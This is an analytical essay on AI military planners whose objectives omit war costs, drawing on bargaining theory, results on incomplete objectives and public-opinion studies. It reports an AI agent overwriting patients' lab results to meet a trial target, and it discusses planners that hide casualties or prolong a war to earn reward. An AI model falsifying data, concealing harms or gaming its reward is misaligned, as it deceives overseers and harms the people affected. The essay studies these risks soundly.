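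Against a weak opponent, though, fear of defeat does little to restrain a leader, so leaving out the destruction is a much more serious error. Suppose A has a wealth of 100, B has 20, and A has a 90 per cent chance of winning. A's expected gain is 0.9 × 0.4 × 20 = 7.2. Its expected loss is 14, with 10 from destruction and 4 from the risk of defeat. Neither an unbiased leader nor one with a bias of 1.5 would attack. A planner that omits the destruction compares 7.2 with 4 and recommends war.

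Jackson and Morelli derive a natural limit on empires by comparing a war's costs with its gains. Once a country is much richer than its neighbours, attacking them is not worthwhile even if it is sure to win, because the war would cost more than it could take from them. A planner that leaves out the destruction has no such limit, and if it is certain of victory it will recommend any war that brings a gain. Leaving out these costs is therefore probably most dangerous in the planners of powerful states.

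Payments can still prevent many of these wars. Jackson and Morelli prove that two unbiased leaders never fight if one can pay the other and the recipient can commit to keeping the peace. The same holds if one side's planner omits only the destruction its own side would suffer, because the other side still counts its own destruction and would rather pay than fight. If both sides are biased strongly enough, no payment satisfies them both.

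### Could omitting costs help a state bargain?

A state may get better terms if its opponent believes the state's planner ignores its own side's war costs. If B makes the offer in the $100 example and knows that A's planner omits A's costs, B has to offer at least $50 instead of $30. A gains $20 without fighting, so it may see little reason to correct the omission.

Jackson and Morelli's example supports this. One country's leader has a bias of 3, and the other's is unbiased. The biased leader expects a gain of 20 from war and feels only a third of the expected loss of 30. War is therefore worth 20 − 10 = 10 to that leader, who will keep the peace for a payment of 10. The unbiased leader expects their country to lose 10 on average from a war, because the possible gains and losses of territory cancel out and only the destruction remains. That leader is therefore just willing to pay. The payment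 leaves the first country's unbiased citizens better off than they would be under an unbiased leader.

In *The accountability of politicians in international crises*, Ashworth and Ramsay (2024) reach a partly similar result about how voters should treat a leader who bears less of the cost of war than they do. When the two countries' combined cost of war would be high enough, voters do best to punish a leader more for backing down than for fighting. The leader then bargains harder, and the rival makes an offer good enough to prevent war. When war would be less costly, voters do best to reward settlement so that the leader takes the full cost of war into account, though some wars still happen.

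These results show that a state can gain by appearing tougher than its citizens are, but only if the other side gives way. If both countries in Jackson and Morelli's example have leaders with a bias of 3, each leader wants a payment of 10 and neither will pay, so war is unavoidable and each country expects to lose 10 to destruction. Two rivals that bought planning software with the same omission could easily end up in this position.

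The gain also depends on A receiving an offer. In the model with a single demand, A chooses the terms, and B decides whether to fight by comparing them with its own cost of war. Whether A's planner counts A's costs does not affect B's answer. Leaving them out only leads A to demand too much, which is why A's true result fell from 0.606 to 0.55.

B also has to know about the omission and believe it. A government can say that its planner ignores losses, but so could any government that wants concessions. Fearon notes that leaders have reason to cultivate a reputation for having lower costs of war than they really do, and that they may fight rather than let others learn the truth. Some historians explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam this way. If a state has to fight wars to build that reputation, it loses much of the bargaining gain.

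AI might make such proof easier to provide. DiGiovanni suggests in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* that advanced AI systems might be able to make credible commitments that humans cannot. A state could perhaps let its rival inspect the planner's objective, but inspection would also help the rival predict the planner's plans, and few armed forces would accept that. Inspection would also prove little if the planner only gives advice, since officers and politicians who do count the costs could reject that advice. To benefit from the omission, a government would have to convince its rival that nobody would overrule the planner, which means giving up a safeguard against the planner's mistakes.

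Concessions can increase the danger of war if the recipient cannot commit to peace, because they make the recipient richer and may improve its chance of winning a later war. Jackson and Morelli describe a country that could prevent an attack by paying 8, but not by paying 10, because the larger payment would raise the attacker's chance of victory from about 50 to 75 per cent. Krainin and Slinkman (2017), in *Bargaining with a biased autocrat*, extend the model to leaders who stay in power for many rounds of bargaining, and find that war sometimes comes only after a substantial delay. Several years of successful threats would therefore be weak evidence that a biased planner is safe.

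Even a state that wanted to use bias deliberately would need to know the full cost of war to choose the right amount. In Jackson and Morelli's variation on their example, the first country picks its leader before it knows whether the winner of a war would take 40 or 60 per cent of the loser's wealth. A bias of 2 avoids war and brings a payment of 5 if the share is 40 per cent, or 10 if it is 60. A bias of 3 brings a payment of 10 if the share is 40 per cent, but leads to war if it is 60. If the country counts the 10 it would lose to destruction, it should choose the higher bias only if the chance of war is below 20 per cent. If it left out that loss, it would accept any chance of war up to 33 per cent.

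## Would a planner limit a cost that it does not count?

The calculations above assume that a planner does nothing to limit a cost missing from its objective. That may be too pessimistic, because many of the costs of war also make it harder to win. Soldiers' deaths leave fewer troops to hold a port, and bombing can drive survivors to join the resistance. Economic damage cuts the supply of fuel and munitions, and an angry public can make a government stop fighting before it reaches its aim. A capable planner that scored plans only by mission success would foresee these effects and prefer plans that avoid them.

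Such a planner in effect gives weight to a harm whenever the harm lowers the chance of success. Suppose success is worth 100 points, as in the port example, and each civilian death provokes enough resistance to lower the chance of success by 0.01 percentage points. Each death then lowers the plan's expected score by 0.01 points. On reflection, the state would subtract 0.1 points for each death, so the planner limits civilian deaths too weakly. If each death provoked ten times as much resistance, the planner would give it the right weight, but only by coincidence.

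A plan's forecast chance of success already includes this indirect effect. The assault's 90 per cent should include any resistance that its 400 deaths would provoke, and the assault still outscores the encirclement if deaths have no weight of their own. In the bargaining model, these effects are likewise part of p, the chance of winning, and add nothing to the counted cost k.

A planner with only indirect reasons to avoid a harm may also find other ways to protect the operation. If public anger over casualties threatens a campaign, hiding the casualties may work as well as preventing them. Some harms even help the operation. For example, refugees who block the enemy's roads could raise a plan's score.

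### Harms that do not affect the outcome

Some losses are too small to change the result. Suppose a force of 10,000 needs 7,000 soldiers to take and hold a port. The first 3,000 losses barely affect its chance of success, so a planner that does not count casualties would accept them for a slight advantage elsewhere. To the state and the soldiers' families, the first death matters as much as the 3,001st. Stronger armed forces have more soldiers to spare, so planners for powerful states would disregard more deaths.

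Every objective also has a horizon, such as the day the port falls or 30 days later, and the planner does not count costs that arise after it. On day 29 of a 30-day plan, the planner values a battalion only for what it can add to the last day's fighting, so it would use up units that the state needs the following month. A longer horizon would correct that, but it would do little to make the planner limit the later cost of caring for disabled veterans, because that cost does not affect whether the port falls.

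The planner also has no indirect reason to spare people who cannot affect the result. A neighbouring country that loses its grain imports may be unable to retaliate, and the residents of a tightly controlled town may be unable to resist. *Misalignment and misuse* (Grace, 2020) describes a likely path to bad outcomes in which AI gives one group what it wants at the expense of "future or distant resources" that the group does not own or care about. Costs beyond the planning horizon and costs to powerless people both fit that description.

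Each of the five costs has a part that affects success and a part that does not:

| Cost | Part the planner has reason to limit | Part it has no reason to limit |
|---|---|---|
| Own casualties | Loss of troops needed later in the campaign | Losses the force can spare; lifelong injuries |
| Civilian harm | Deaths that provoke resistance or turn allies away during the campaign | Deaths among people who cannot resist; later deaths from ruined water plants and hospitals |
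| Economic damage | Shortages of fuel, munitions and transport | Debt, reconstruction and other countries' lost trade |
| Domestic political costs | Opposition that could stop the war early | Seats lost after the aim is achieved |
| Reputational costs | An ally's refusal of bases or overflight during the campaign | Distrust in later crises |

A planner would do the most to limit its own side's casualties and lost supplies, since it would fail if it ran out of soldiers or fuel. It would do little to limit reputational costs, because most of them come too late to affect the plan. How much it limits domestic political costs would depend on timing, since a plan that wins before the next election may escape most of them. It would protect foreign civilians according to how much trouble they could cause, regardless of how much they suffer.

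A designer might try to strengthen these indirect reasons by awarding points for useful intermediate goals, such as control of the air. However, in the main example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), even a small reward for an intermediate goal makes a system that maximises its average score stay at that goal indefinitely and never go on to the final one. A planner that earned points for every day of air superiority could likewise gain by prolonging a war. The danger is smaller if the objective scores a whole campaign once, at its end.

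### A choice between two plans

Suppose plan A has a 0.90 chance of success and would kill 200 people, while plan B has a 0.91 chance and would kill 5,000. Both probabilities already account for how the deaths would affect the operation. A planner that gives the deaths no further weight chooses B because it is more likely to succeed.

Plan B adds 0.01 of the value of success but causes 4,800 more deaths than plan A. The two plans tie if each death is weighted at 0.01/4,800, or 1/480,000, of the value of success, and any higher weight favours A. A state should therefore choose B only if it would accept more than 480,000 deaths to turn certain failure into certain success. In the port example, the state treated success as worth 1,000 deaths. With those weights and no other costs, A scores 90 − 20 = 70 and B scores 91 − 500 = −409.

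B's advantage, which decides the choice, may not be real. If the planner estimates each plan's chance of success from simulated battles, it needs nearly 7,000 runs of each plan before a gap of one percentage point is twice its standard error. With a few hundred runs, B could easily come out ahead by luck. More runs would not correct mistakes in the simulator.

If both plans had a 0.90 chance of success, the planner would have no reason to prefer either. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) analyses such ties in the training of language models, where a model may earn the same reward for a correct answer whether or not it follows the user's other instructions. If the missing part of the reward favours one of two tied actions, the other is still optimal by the system's own objective but worse by the complete one. Giving deaths even a tiny weight in the objective would make the planner choose the plan with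 fewer deaths.

A planner that searches more widely finds more choices like the one between A and B. Suppose each wave of bombardment added to plan A halves the chance of failure and doubles the deaths. One extra wave gives a 95 per cent chance of success and 400 deaths, and five extra waves give 99.7 per cent and 6,400 deaths. The fifth wave adds only 0.3 percentage points to the chance of success and kills 3,200 more people. A staff with time to examine only the first two plans would choose the one with 400 deaths, which scores 55 under the state's full objective. If a planner examined all six, it would choose the one with 6,400 deaths, which scores about −540.

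If a planner has a complete objective and accurate forecasts, examining more plans never leads to a worse choice, because the best plan on a longer list is at least as good as the best on a shorter one. If the objective omits deaths, however, examining more plans can lead to a worse choice. A wider search may also find plans that both improve the odds of success and save lives, and the planner would take those too. Once it has used up such improvements, any further gain in the chance of success has to come at the expense of something else, and the planner has no reason to protect anything its objective omits.

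When a planner leaves out deaths, the state's loss is at most its weight per death times the number of extra deaths in the chosen plan compared with the best one. If no plan on the list killed more than 500 people, the loss in the port example could not exceed 50 points. A constraint on deaths is therefore useful even when it is too loose to make the planner choose the best plan.

### The theorem on incomplete objectives

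*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a general account of what happens when an AI system optimises only some of the things people value. It builds on the comparison in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) between designing an AI system and writing a contract. A contract cannot specify what should happen in every situation, and a designer has the same difficulty turning a goal into a reward function.

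Their model describes the world by a list of attributes, and people's true utility rises whenever any attribute rises. For a war planner, the attributes might be the chance of victory, the number of civilians alive and the number of houses standing. Resources are limited and a higher level of any attribute uses more of them, so once they are all in use, the system can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute has a lowest possible level. The system's objective includes only some of the attributes, and the system keeps changing the world until it cannot raise its score any further.

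By the first theorem, if this process settles down, every uncounted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If one were still above that level, the system could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a counted attribute. That would increase the system's score, so the process could not have finished. The system lowers uncounted attributes only to free resources for counted ones, not out of hostility.

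Under the second theorem, optimisation pushes true utility below any chosen level if two conditions hold. Some uncounted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and moving the world far enough in any direction must eventually lead to something impossible or something people would hate. The second condition, called compactness, is likely to hold when each further gain in a counted attribute is worth less to people or displaces more of something else. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends online content. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but its objective covers only two of these. Whichever two it covers, continued optimisation eventually leaves the designers worse off than they were at the start.

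### Does war planning meet the assumptions?

War planning only partly meets the resource assumption. Protecting civilians often uses something the operation needs. A warning gives up surprise, precise weapons are scarce, and a pause for evacuation takes time. But killing people in a village far from the port frees no resources for capturing it, and may make success less likely by provoking resistance. The first theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a planner to kill everyone it can, though the argument behind it suggests that the planner will sacrifice lives wherever saving them would make success even slightly less likely.

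In the reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, one reviewer objected that the paper's results depend heavily on its assumptions of strict increase. The reviewer paraphrased the first theorem as the claim that if moving in one direction always makes more utility available elsewhere, an optimal agent will move that way as far as it can.

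In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth finds further problems with the second theorem. The theorem shows that true utility would fall if the lowest possible levels were low enough, but in a given case they may not be. In one of Neth's examples, people value happiness (x) and beauty (y) equally, neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them so that 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. The best possible world has about 3.32 of each, a total of 6.64. A system that counts only happiness ends with about 4.25 of it and no beauty. This is a loss for a world that began with 3 of each, but a small gain for one that began with 2 of each. Compactness also rules out any scale of value that limits how bad things can get, although optimising an incomplete objective can do harm on such a scale too.

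Neth proposes a simpler condition, Actual Balance. It holds when some uncounted attribute is above its lowest level now and every possible world in which it reaches that level is worse than the present one. Optimisation that drives all uncounted attributes to their lowest levels must then leave people worse off than they were. Civilian lives fit this condition well, because the port's residents are alive now and few states would say that capturing the port could make up for killing them all. But the argument still relies on the first theorem, which assumes that reducing an uncounted attribute always frees resources for a counted one.

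These results also concern the long run. Neth notes that they give no rate at which things get worse, so a military staff cannot use them to estimate the harm from a planner that compares a thousand plans and stops.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, extend the analysis to underweighted costs. Their system counts every attribute that people value but may give them the wrong weights. It still ends at an efficient outcome, meaning one where nothing can improve without something else getting worse. But for any efficient outcome that people would regard as terrible, some set of wrong weights leads the system to it. In their example, an AI system running a restaurant counts both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction, yet may sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. Cross and colleagues prove only that such weights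 exist and do not estimate how likely they are.

Underweighting a cost is still a much less serious fault than omitting it. A planner that gives deaths any positive weight will not accept extra deaths for no gain. The weight from the port example could be too small by a factor of more than 400, and the planner would still choose plan A over plan B.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. One is to require the system to leave every uncounted attribute as it is, so that any rise in its score is a real gain. A NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that the world changes by itself, so a system told to keep a growing tree the same height would have to keep cutting it. A war planner under this rule could hardly recommend fighting, since any battle changes many things its objective does not mention.

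The other remedy is to revise the objective regularly, so that it always covers what people care about most at the time. This guarantees improvement if the system works slowly enough for people to keep up, and if it reduces uncounted attributes only to gain something it counts. War fits the second condition badly, because a planner that does not count destruction may choose a plan that destroys things for no benefit. Neth adds that these revisions require people to measure the things they left out, which they often left out because they could not measure them. Neth also considers stopping the system when things get worse, but the effects may appear only after a delay, as deaths from a ruined water plant do.

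### What greater capability adds

The planner that chose plan B may have forecast the plan's 5,000 deaths perfectly. Making a planner more capable mainly improves its forecasts of harm, not the weight its objective gives to that harm. A more capable planner might predict that a strike on a power station would leave hospitals without electricity, that this would turn a neutral tribe hostile, and that the tribe could cut a supply route. It would then avoid the strike for reasons a weaker planner would miss. But it would also be better at working around such problems. If it found another supply route, for example, it would again have no reason to spare the power station.

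A more capable system also searches more effectively, so a small error in its objective can have a large effect. Cross and colleagues describe an AI system that controls two railway switches. Its objective scores three of the four settings correctly but gives the highest score to the fourth, which makes two trains crash. A system that chose settings at random would cause the crash a quarter of the time, while one that always found the highest score would cause it every time.

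*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) makes a broader argument of this kind. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The paper argues that in realistic settings a system's objective will always differ somewhat from what its designers intended, and that strong optimisation could then lead to loss of human control. It concludes that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. The step to loss of control assumes that capable agents with very different goals would seek similar means, such as resources, an assumption that the argument about plans A and B does not need.

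Cross and colleagues suggest limiting optimisation with quantilizers, systems that choose from a top fraction of the options instead of always taking the best. Suppose A and B were the only plans that scored within two percentage points of the best. A military planner that chose at random among such plans would pick A about half the time. That is better than always choosing B, but much worse than giving deaths a small weight in the objective.

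Experiments with language models also suggest that knowing about a harm is not enough to make an AI system limit it. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents office tasks in which a performance target was difficult or impossible to meet honestly. The instructions also stated ethical or legal limits. In one task, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial but found only 30. The agent overwrote the laboratory results of the 25 ineligible patients so that they would qualify.

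Across the 12 models tested, the share of runs with deliberate violations ranged from zero to 62.8 per cent, and models often rated their own actions unethical afterwards. Newer models were not reliably better than their predecessors, as the violation rate rose in four product families and fell in five. One model had no violations, so a low rate is achievable. These were simulated office tasks with stated limits, and a cost that nobody mentions may be even easier to disregard.

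### Costs that nobody listed

A planner built on a language model may not need a complete list of costs. The model has learned from histories, legal codes, news reports and novels, so it interprets an instruction to seize a port in light of much of what people normally expect of a commander. It might warn residents before an attack without being told to. This is probably the best reason to think that leaving a cost out of a written objective will do less harm than leaving it out of a formula.

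Current evidence suggests that models infer unstated requirements, but unreliably. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 everyday requests with unstated conditions. For instance, a user who asks a model to delete old documents to free up space presumably wants to keep active projects and files that have no backup. The models could discover these conditions by looking around a simulated device. The best model met all the conditions in 48.3 per cent of the scenarios. That figure understates what models can do, because the study kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed. The models also date from around the end of 2025, and newer ones may do considerably better. Tests with military scenarios are more direct evidence of how models treat the costs of war.

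Even a model that reliably infers the omitted costs can limit them only if it chooses the plan. If staff using a system like Thunderforge rank plans by the chance of victory in its simulators, plan B comes first regardless of what the language model has learned about civilian deaths. Reinforcement learning on simulated victories could also weaken the tendencies a model acquired from human writing.

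The model also has to infer how much weight to give a harm such as civilian deaths. Almost any weight is enough to decide between plans A and B. For the port, it would recommend the encirclement only if its weight exceeded the threshold of about 0.057 points per death. Human writing is full of disagreement about how many lives a military aim is worth, so two models that had both learned to count civilian deaths could still recommend opposite plans.

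## How much does each kind of cost restrain decisions about war?

People disagree about these weights too, but surveys, statistics on past disputes and histories of particular wars show roughly how much each of the five costs has restrained human leaders and publics. They also show how much restraint a state might lose by following a planner that left one out.

Ruinous wars are weak evidence that leaders ignored the costs, because the leaders may have weighed the costs fully but forecast them badly. Renic (2026) writes in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* that belligerents have overestimated their chance of victory and underestimated the cost for as long as people have fought wars. Surveys avoid this problem by stating the costs outright, but most of them poll the public, who do not decide whether to fight. Public opinion does seem to influence the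 people who decide. Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) cite experiments in *Too brutal for war* in which polling data changed politicians' views on international issues and public resistance made military officers wary of recommending force.

### Own casualties

Between 1945 and 2005 the United States fought three sustained ground wars in which more than 300 of its troops died in action: Korea, Vietnam and Iraq. Mueller (2005), in *The Iraq Syndrome*, found that support for all three fell as American deaths mounted. It fell steeply at first, as reluctant supporters changed their minds, and more slowly once mainly committed supporters remained. But Americans tolerated far fewer deaths in Iraq than in Vietnam. By early 2005, when about 1,500 had died, over half of Americans thought the Iraq war was a mistake. Opposition to the Vietnam war reached that level only in early 1968, when nearly 20,000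 had died. Mueller attributes the difference to Americans valuing the stakes in Iraq much less, which fits the bargaining model, where a cost matters in proportion to the prize.

In a 1973 book on Korea and Vietnam, Mueller estimated that support fell by about 15 percentage points each time American casualties grew tenfold. On that pattern, support falls as much when casualties rise from 100 to 1,000 as when they rise from 1,000 to 10,000, so each early casualty reduces support more than each later one. By contrast, a planner that protects only the troops it needs for victory gives the least weight to the first losses.

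In *Casualties, Polls, and the Iraq War*, Reifler and Gelpi defend a rival view, developed with the political scientist Peter Feaver, that the public tolerates even mounting casualties as long as it expects to win. Mueller replies that good news from Iraq, such as the capture of Saddam Hussein, raised support only briefly. He also argues that better news was unlikely to win back the war's opponents, because more than 80 per cent of them felt strongly about it. Feaver and Gelpi calculated that Americans would on average accept 6,861 military deaths to bring democracy to Congo, a figure Mueller treats as a curiosity.

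Polls taken over time cannot easily show how much deaths themselves reduce support for a war, because a rising death toll is also a sign that the war is going badly. Answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In August 2005, 54 per cent of Americans favoured keeping troops in Iraq when the question mentioned restoring civil order. In another poll that month, only 36 per cent favoured keeping "a large number" of troops there when the alternative was to bring most of them home.

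The dispute affects how much political damage would result from leaving casualties out of a planner's objective. If Reifler and Gelpi are right, a planner that maximises the chance of victory also protects public support to some extent, and leaving out casualties does the most political harm in wars the state may lose. If Mueller is right, support falls even when a bloody plan is working. On both views, the planner would rank assaults that kill many soldiers above slower or more cautious operations with slightly worse odds of victory.

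Drones offer a test of what happens when a state can fight without losing any of its own personnel. Walsh and Schulzke (2015), in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, had more than 3,000 Americans each read one of 12 mock news stories about a planned American attack in Yemen. The stories varied the purpose of the attack and whether it used drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops, and the drone stories stated that no American personnel would be at risk. Readers supported drones more than ground troops whatever the purpose, and more than piloted aircraft for every purpose except humanitarian intervention. But the differences were small. The gap in support between drones and ground troops was about as large as the gap between women and men, so it would matter only if the public was closely divided.

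Even that may be an overestimate. Readers could have taken the choice of weapon as a clue about the conflict, since leaders may choose drones when ground troops would be in most danger. *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (2020) describes three further experiments in which participants believed the weather had determined the choice, and support for the two kinds of attack did not differ. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a summary of a doctoral dissertation, likewise reports that robotic weapons had no significant effect on Russian public support for an intervention. But the dissertation's model of a confrontation between major powers suggests that autonomous weapons could make war somewhat more likely by improving the chances of success, reducing the economic cost and raising the political benefits of fighting.

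These studies concern real reductions in casualties. A drone that replaces a pilot lowers the state's true cost of war, cA, so a planner with a complete objective would rightly recommend force a little more often. Omitting casualties from the objective doesn't reduce them, and it removes the planner's main reason to use drones. For example, if a ground raid had a 90 per cent chance of success and would kill 40 of the state's soldiers, while a drone strike had an 88 per cent chance and would kill none, a planner without a casualty term would choose the raid.

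The public would learn of those 40 deaths afterwards. During the Iraq war the American military tried to keep pictures of flag-draped coffins from the public, but Mueller argues that people did not need the pictures to understand that casualties were rising. So the small effects in the drone experiments are weak evidence of how the public would react to a planner's omission.

### Civilian harm

In 2015 the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked a representative sample of Americans to imagine a war with Iran. The United States could continue a ground invasion that would kill an estimated 20,000 American soldiers, or launch a nuclear attack on an Iranian city that would kill an estimated 100,000 civilians. In *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, they report that 56 per cent preferred the nuclear attack. When other participants were offered a conventional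 air strike that would kill the same number of civilians, 67 per cent preferred it to the invasion.

Another version raised the civilian deaths to 2 million. In Stanford News (2017), Sagan says the study's most shocking finding is that 60 per cent of Americans would approve of such a strike. Approval meant backing a president who had ordered it. Fewer people, 47.7 per cent, preferred the strike themselves, according to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*. If those people compared only the deaths, they gave an Iranian civilian less than a hundredth of the weight of an American soldier, but they may have had other motives. Based on participants' written reasons, War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* suggests that deep hatred of Iran could explain much of the support. When the choices included a negotiated deal, 41.1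 per cent chose it and 40.3 per cent still preferred the nuclear strike.

In *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020), Carpenter and Montgomery repeated a key part of the experiment and reached a more hopeful conclusion. The original had forced people to choose between killing civilians and losing soldiers. According to UMass Amherst, when they let people answer in their own words, most rejected both options and proposed negotiation, withdrawal or air attacks on military targets. Over 80 per cent agreed that civilians should never be the object of an attack. People who were first asked to think about law and ethics were much less likely to approve the strike.

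Using an AI war planner is closer to the forced choice. If the planner gives a commander an invasion and a bombardment as the two leading options, the commander faces the same kind of choice as Sagan and Valentino's participants. Whoever set up the task determines whether the list includes negotiation or withdrawal.

Allison and colleagues tested the trade-off between deaths and effectiveness more finely by asking 1,046 Americans to judge ten pairs of possible strikes on a Chinese or Russian munitions factory. Each strike had a 95 or 65 per cent chance of success and would kill "some", "many" or "a massive amount" of people, and the weapon varied from cyber attack to nuclear bomb. The number of deaths influenced support most, ahead of effectiveness. The type of weapon had a separate effect. When a nuclear strike with a 95 per cent chance of success competed with a non-nuclear strike with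 a 65 per cent chance, people chose the non-nuclear strike 76 per cent of the time. A planner that scored only success would always choose the nuclear strike. The participants came from an online panel and risked nothing themselves, but *Kettles of Hawks*, a survey in the United States, Britain, France and Israel, also found that support for strikes falls as civilian deaths rise. People who valued their compatriots well above foreign civilians judged the strikes differently from the rest.

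The surveys suggest that most people dislike killing foreign civilians and will accept a less effective strike to avoid it, but that many stop objecting when the alternative is losing their own soldiers. This makes it risky to repair an objective one cost at a time. Suppose the state in the port example has two options. If it sends in infantry, it has a 90 per cent chance of success, and it would lose 300 soldiers and kill 50 civilians. If it flattens the town first, it has an 88 per cent chance, and it would lose 50 soldiers and kill 3,000 civilians. Success is worth 100 points, and each counted death subtracts 0.1 points.

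| Deaths that the planner counts | Infantry | Bombardment | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 88 | Infantry |
| Own soldiers only | 60 | 83 | Bombardment |
| Civilians only | 85 | −212 | Infantry |
| Both | 55 | −217 | Infantry |

If a planner that counts no deaths is changed to count only those of its own side's soldiers, it gains a reason to trade civilians' lives for soldiers' lives. This partial fix seems quite likely, because simulators track a side's own casualties by default and voters notice them most.

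Human governments have made similar trades. Mueller (2014), in *Iraq Syndrome Redux*, argues that public aversion to war after Iraq led the United States to act cautiously in Libya in 2011 and let its allies lead. Renic points out that the military result was never in doubt, but that Libya then collapsed politically and slave markets appeared on its coast. A planner that scored only the chance of victory and its own side's losses would have rated the intervention very highly.

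Civilian deaths might also restrain a planner indirectly, by making the war harder to win. The best evidence comes from counterinsurgency, and it conflicts. *Who Takes the Blame?* (Condra and Shapiro, 2012) compared Iraqi districts week by week and found that insurgent attacks rose after coalition forces killed civilians and fell after insurgents did. *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas, 2011) found that bombing shifted control of villages towards the Viet Cong. But *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (Lyall, 2009) matched Chechen villages shelled by Russian artillery with similar villages that were not shelled, and found that insurgent attacks fell by about 24 per cent more in the shelled villages.

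The three studies cover different wars and different lengths of time, so each may be right about its own case. If so, a planner with no term for civilian harm in its objective would avoid harming civilians in Iraq but shell them in Chechnya, and leaving out that term would most favor plans for heavy bombardments and sieges.

### Economic damage

Oneal and Russett (1997), in *The Classical Liberals Were Right*, examined pairs of states from 1950 to 1985. They measured each pair's trade relative to the size of the economy of the state that depended on it less, because that state had less to lose if the trade stopped. Pairs with higher figures had fewer militarised disputes, even after they allowed for democracy, alliances and relative power in the analysis.

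Trade may be partly a result of peace, since firms avoid markets where they expect war. In Gartzke's statistical models in *The Capitalist Peace* (2007), economic development, open capital markets and similar foreign-policy interests seemed to explain more of the peace than trade or democracy did. Gartzke, Li and Boehmer had earlier questioned whether the fear of losing trade prevents war, in *Investing in the Peace* (2001). If both states know that war would ruin state A's exports, state B can demand more from A. They argued that open economies help mainly because threats frighten investors. A leader who keeps threatening while capital leaves shows that the threat is serious, so the two sides can settle without fighting to learn each other's resolve.

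The bargaining model supports part of each view. In the earlier $100 example, A would lose $20 by fighting, B would lose between $0 and $40, and A's best demand was $60, with a 25 per cent risk of war. If war would also destroy trade worth $10 to each side, A's best demand is still $60, but B would lose at least $10 by fighting, so B always accepts and there is no risk of war. If A's planner leaves out A's $10 of lost trade, A demands $65 and runs a 12.5 per cent risk of war.

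The omission would also weaken the signal that Gartzke, Li and Boehmer describe. If B knows that A's plans come from a system whose objective leaves out capital flight, A's persistence during a market panic is weaker evidence of how much A wants the prize.

A national total of a war's costs doesn't show which groups bear them. In *War as a Redistributive Problem*, Davis models a government that divides gains between two domestic groups. The gains from war go first to one group, such as arms contractors, and the gains from a peaceful settlement go first to the other. If the government can transfer money between the groups for free, it settles no matter how much it favors the contractors, because it can take the larger gain from peace and give them their share. War becomes attractive when transfers are costly, for example because taxation wastes some of the money or voters object to paying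 off contractors.

In an invented case based on Davis's set-up, a government can settle for 100 or fight a war that it is certain to win and that is worth 80 after costs. When it moves money from the peace group to the war group, 30 per cent is lost, while transfers in the other direction lose nothing. If the government weights the groups equally, it settles, because with the diminishing returns that Davis assumes, 50 for the peace group and 35 for the war group is better than the 40 each that war would give. If it weights the war group three times as heavily, it fights, because war gives that group 60 instead of 52.5. Uneven transfers like these are one possible source of political bias.

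*Borrowing Support for War* (Flores-Macías and Kreps, 2017) found that people support a war less if the government pays for it with a special tax than if it borrows. Borrowing makes the cost easier to overlook for voters, and probably for the people who design an AI war planner's objective.

An objective that counted government spending but omitted private losses would favour plans that shift damage onto firms and trading partners, such as closing a strait instead of escorting ships through it. If it omitted economic damage altogether, long mobilisations and attacks on ports and refineries would also rank higher.

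### Domestic political costs

Leaders have reason to fear voters after a bad war. Discontent over Korea helped Dwight Eisenhower win the presidency in 1952, though Mueller notes that Eisenhower never seemed to have much of a plan for ending the war. Mueller thinks wars hurt the party that began them by creating a vague distrust of the people in charge. He finds the effect on congressional elections less clear.

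The same fear can keep a war going. Goemans argues in *War and Punishment* (2000) that leaders of partly repressive regimes may face exile, prison or death after even a modest defeat. A larger defeat can hardly make things worse for them, so they fight on, hoping to recover. Croco found in *The Decider's Dilemma* (2011) that voters punish a losing leader mainly when that leader is responsible for the war. A successor from the opposition can accept poor terms more safely than the leader who started the war.

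*Audience costs* are the penalties a leader suffers at home for making a public threat and then backing down. They give leaders another incentive to escalate. Fearon proposed in 1994 that these penalties help make threats believable, because a leader who will lose support by retreating is less likely to be bluffing. Leaders who answer to voters may therefore be able to signal their intentions more clearly.

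In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) tested whether the public penalizes leaders for making empty threats. He described to American adults a crisis in which one country invades another. In one version, the president stays out. In the other, the president threatens to use force but does nothing when the invasion continues. The outcome abroad is the same in both versions, but disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat.

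Critics doubt that audience costs matter much in real crises. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, argue that leaders usually keep their threats vague, and that the public cares more about whether the policy was sensible than about whether the leader kept their word. Trachtenberg (2012), in *Audience Costs*, examined about a dozen crises between great powers and found little sign that audience costs had decided any of them. Mueller's cases also support this doubt. Ronald Reagan easily won re-election months after withdrawing American troops from Lebanon, where a bomb had killed 241 Americans, and voters had largely forgotten Bill Clinton's withdrawal from Somalia by the next election.

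Such cases cannot rule out large audience costs, because leaders who expected a heavy penalty would avoid making the threat or would carry it out. Some of the penalty Tomz measured may also be for making the threat at all, rather than for backing down. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, separated the two reactions and found that a substantial part of the disapproval came from people who disliked the threat of force. Hawks mostly punished leaders for backing down, while doves mostly punished them for making the threat.

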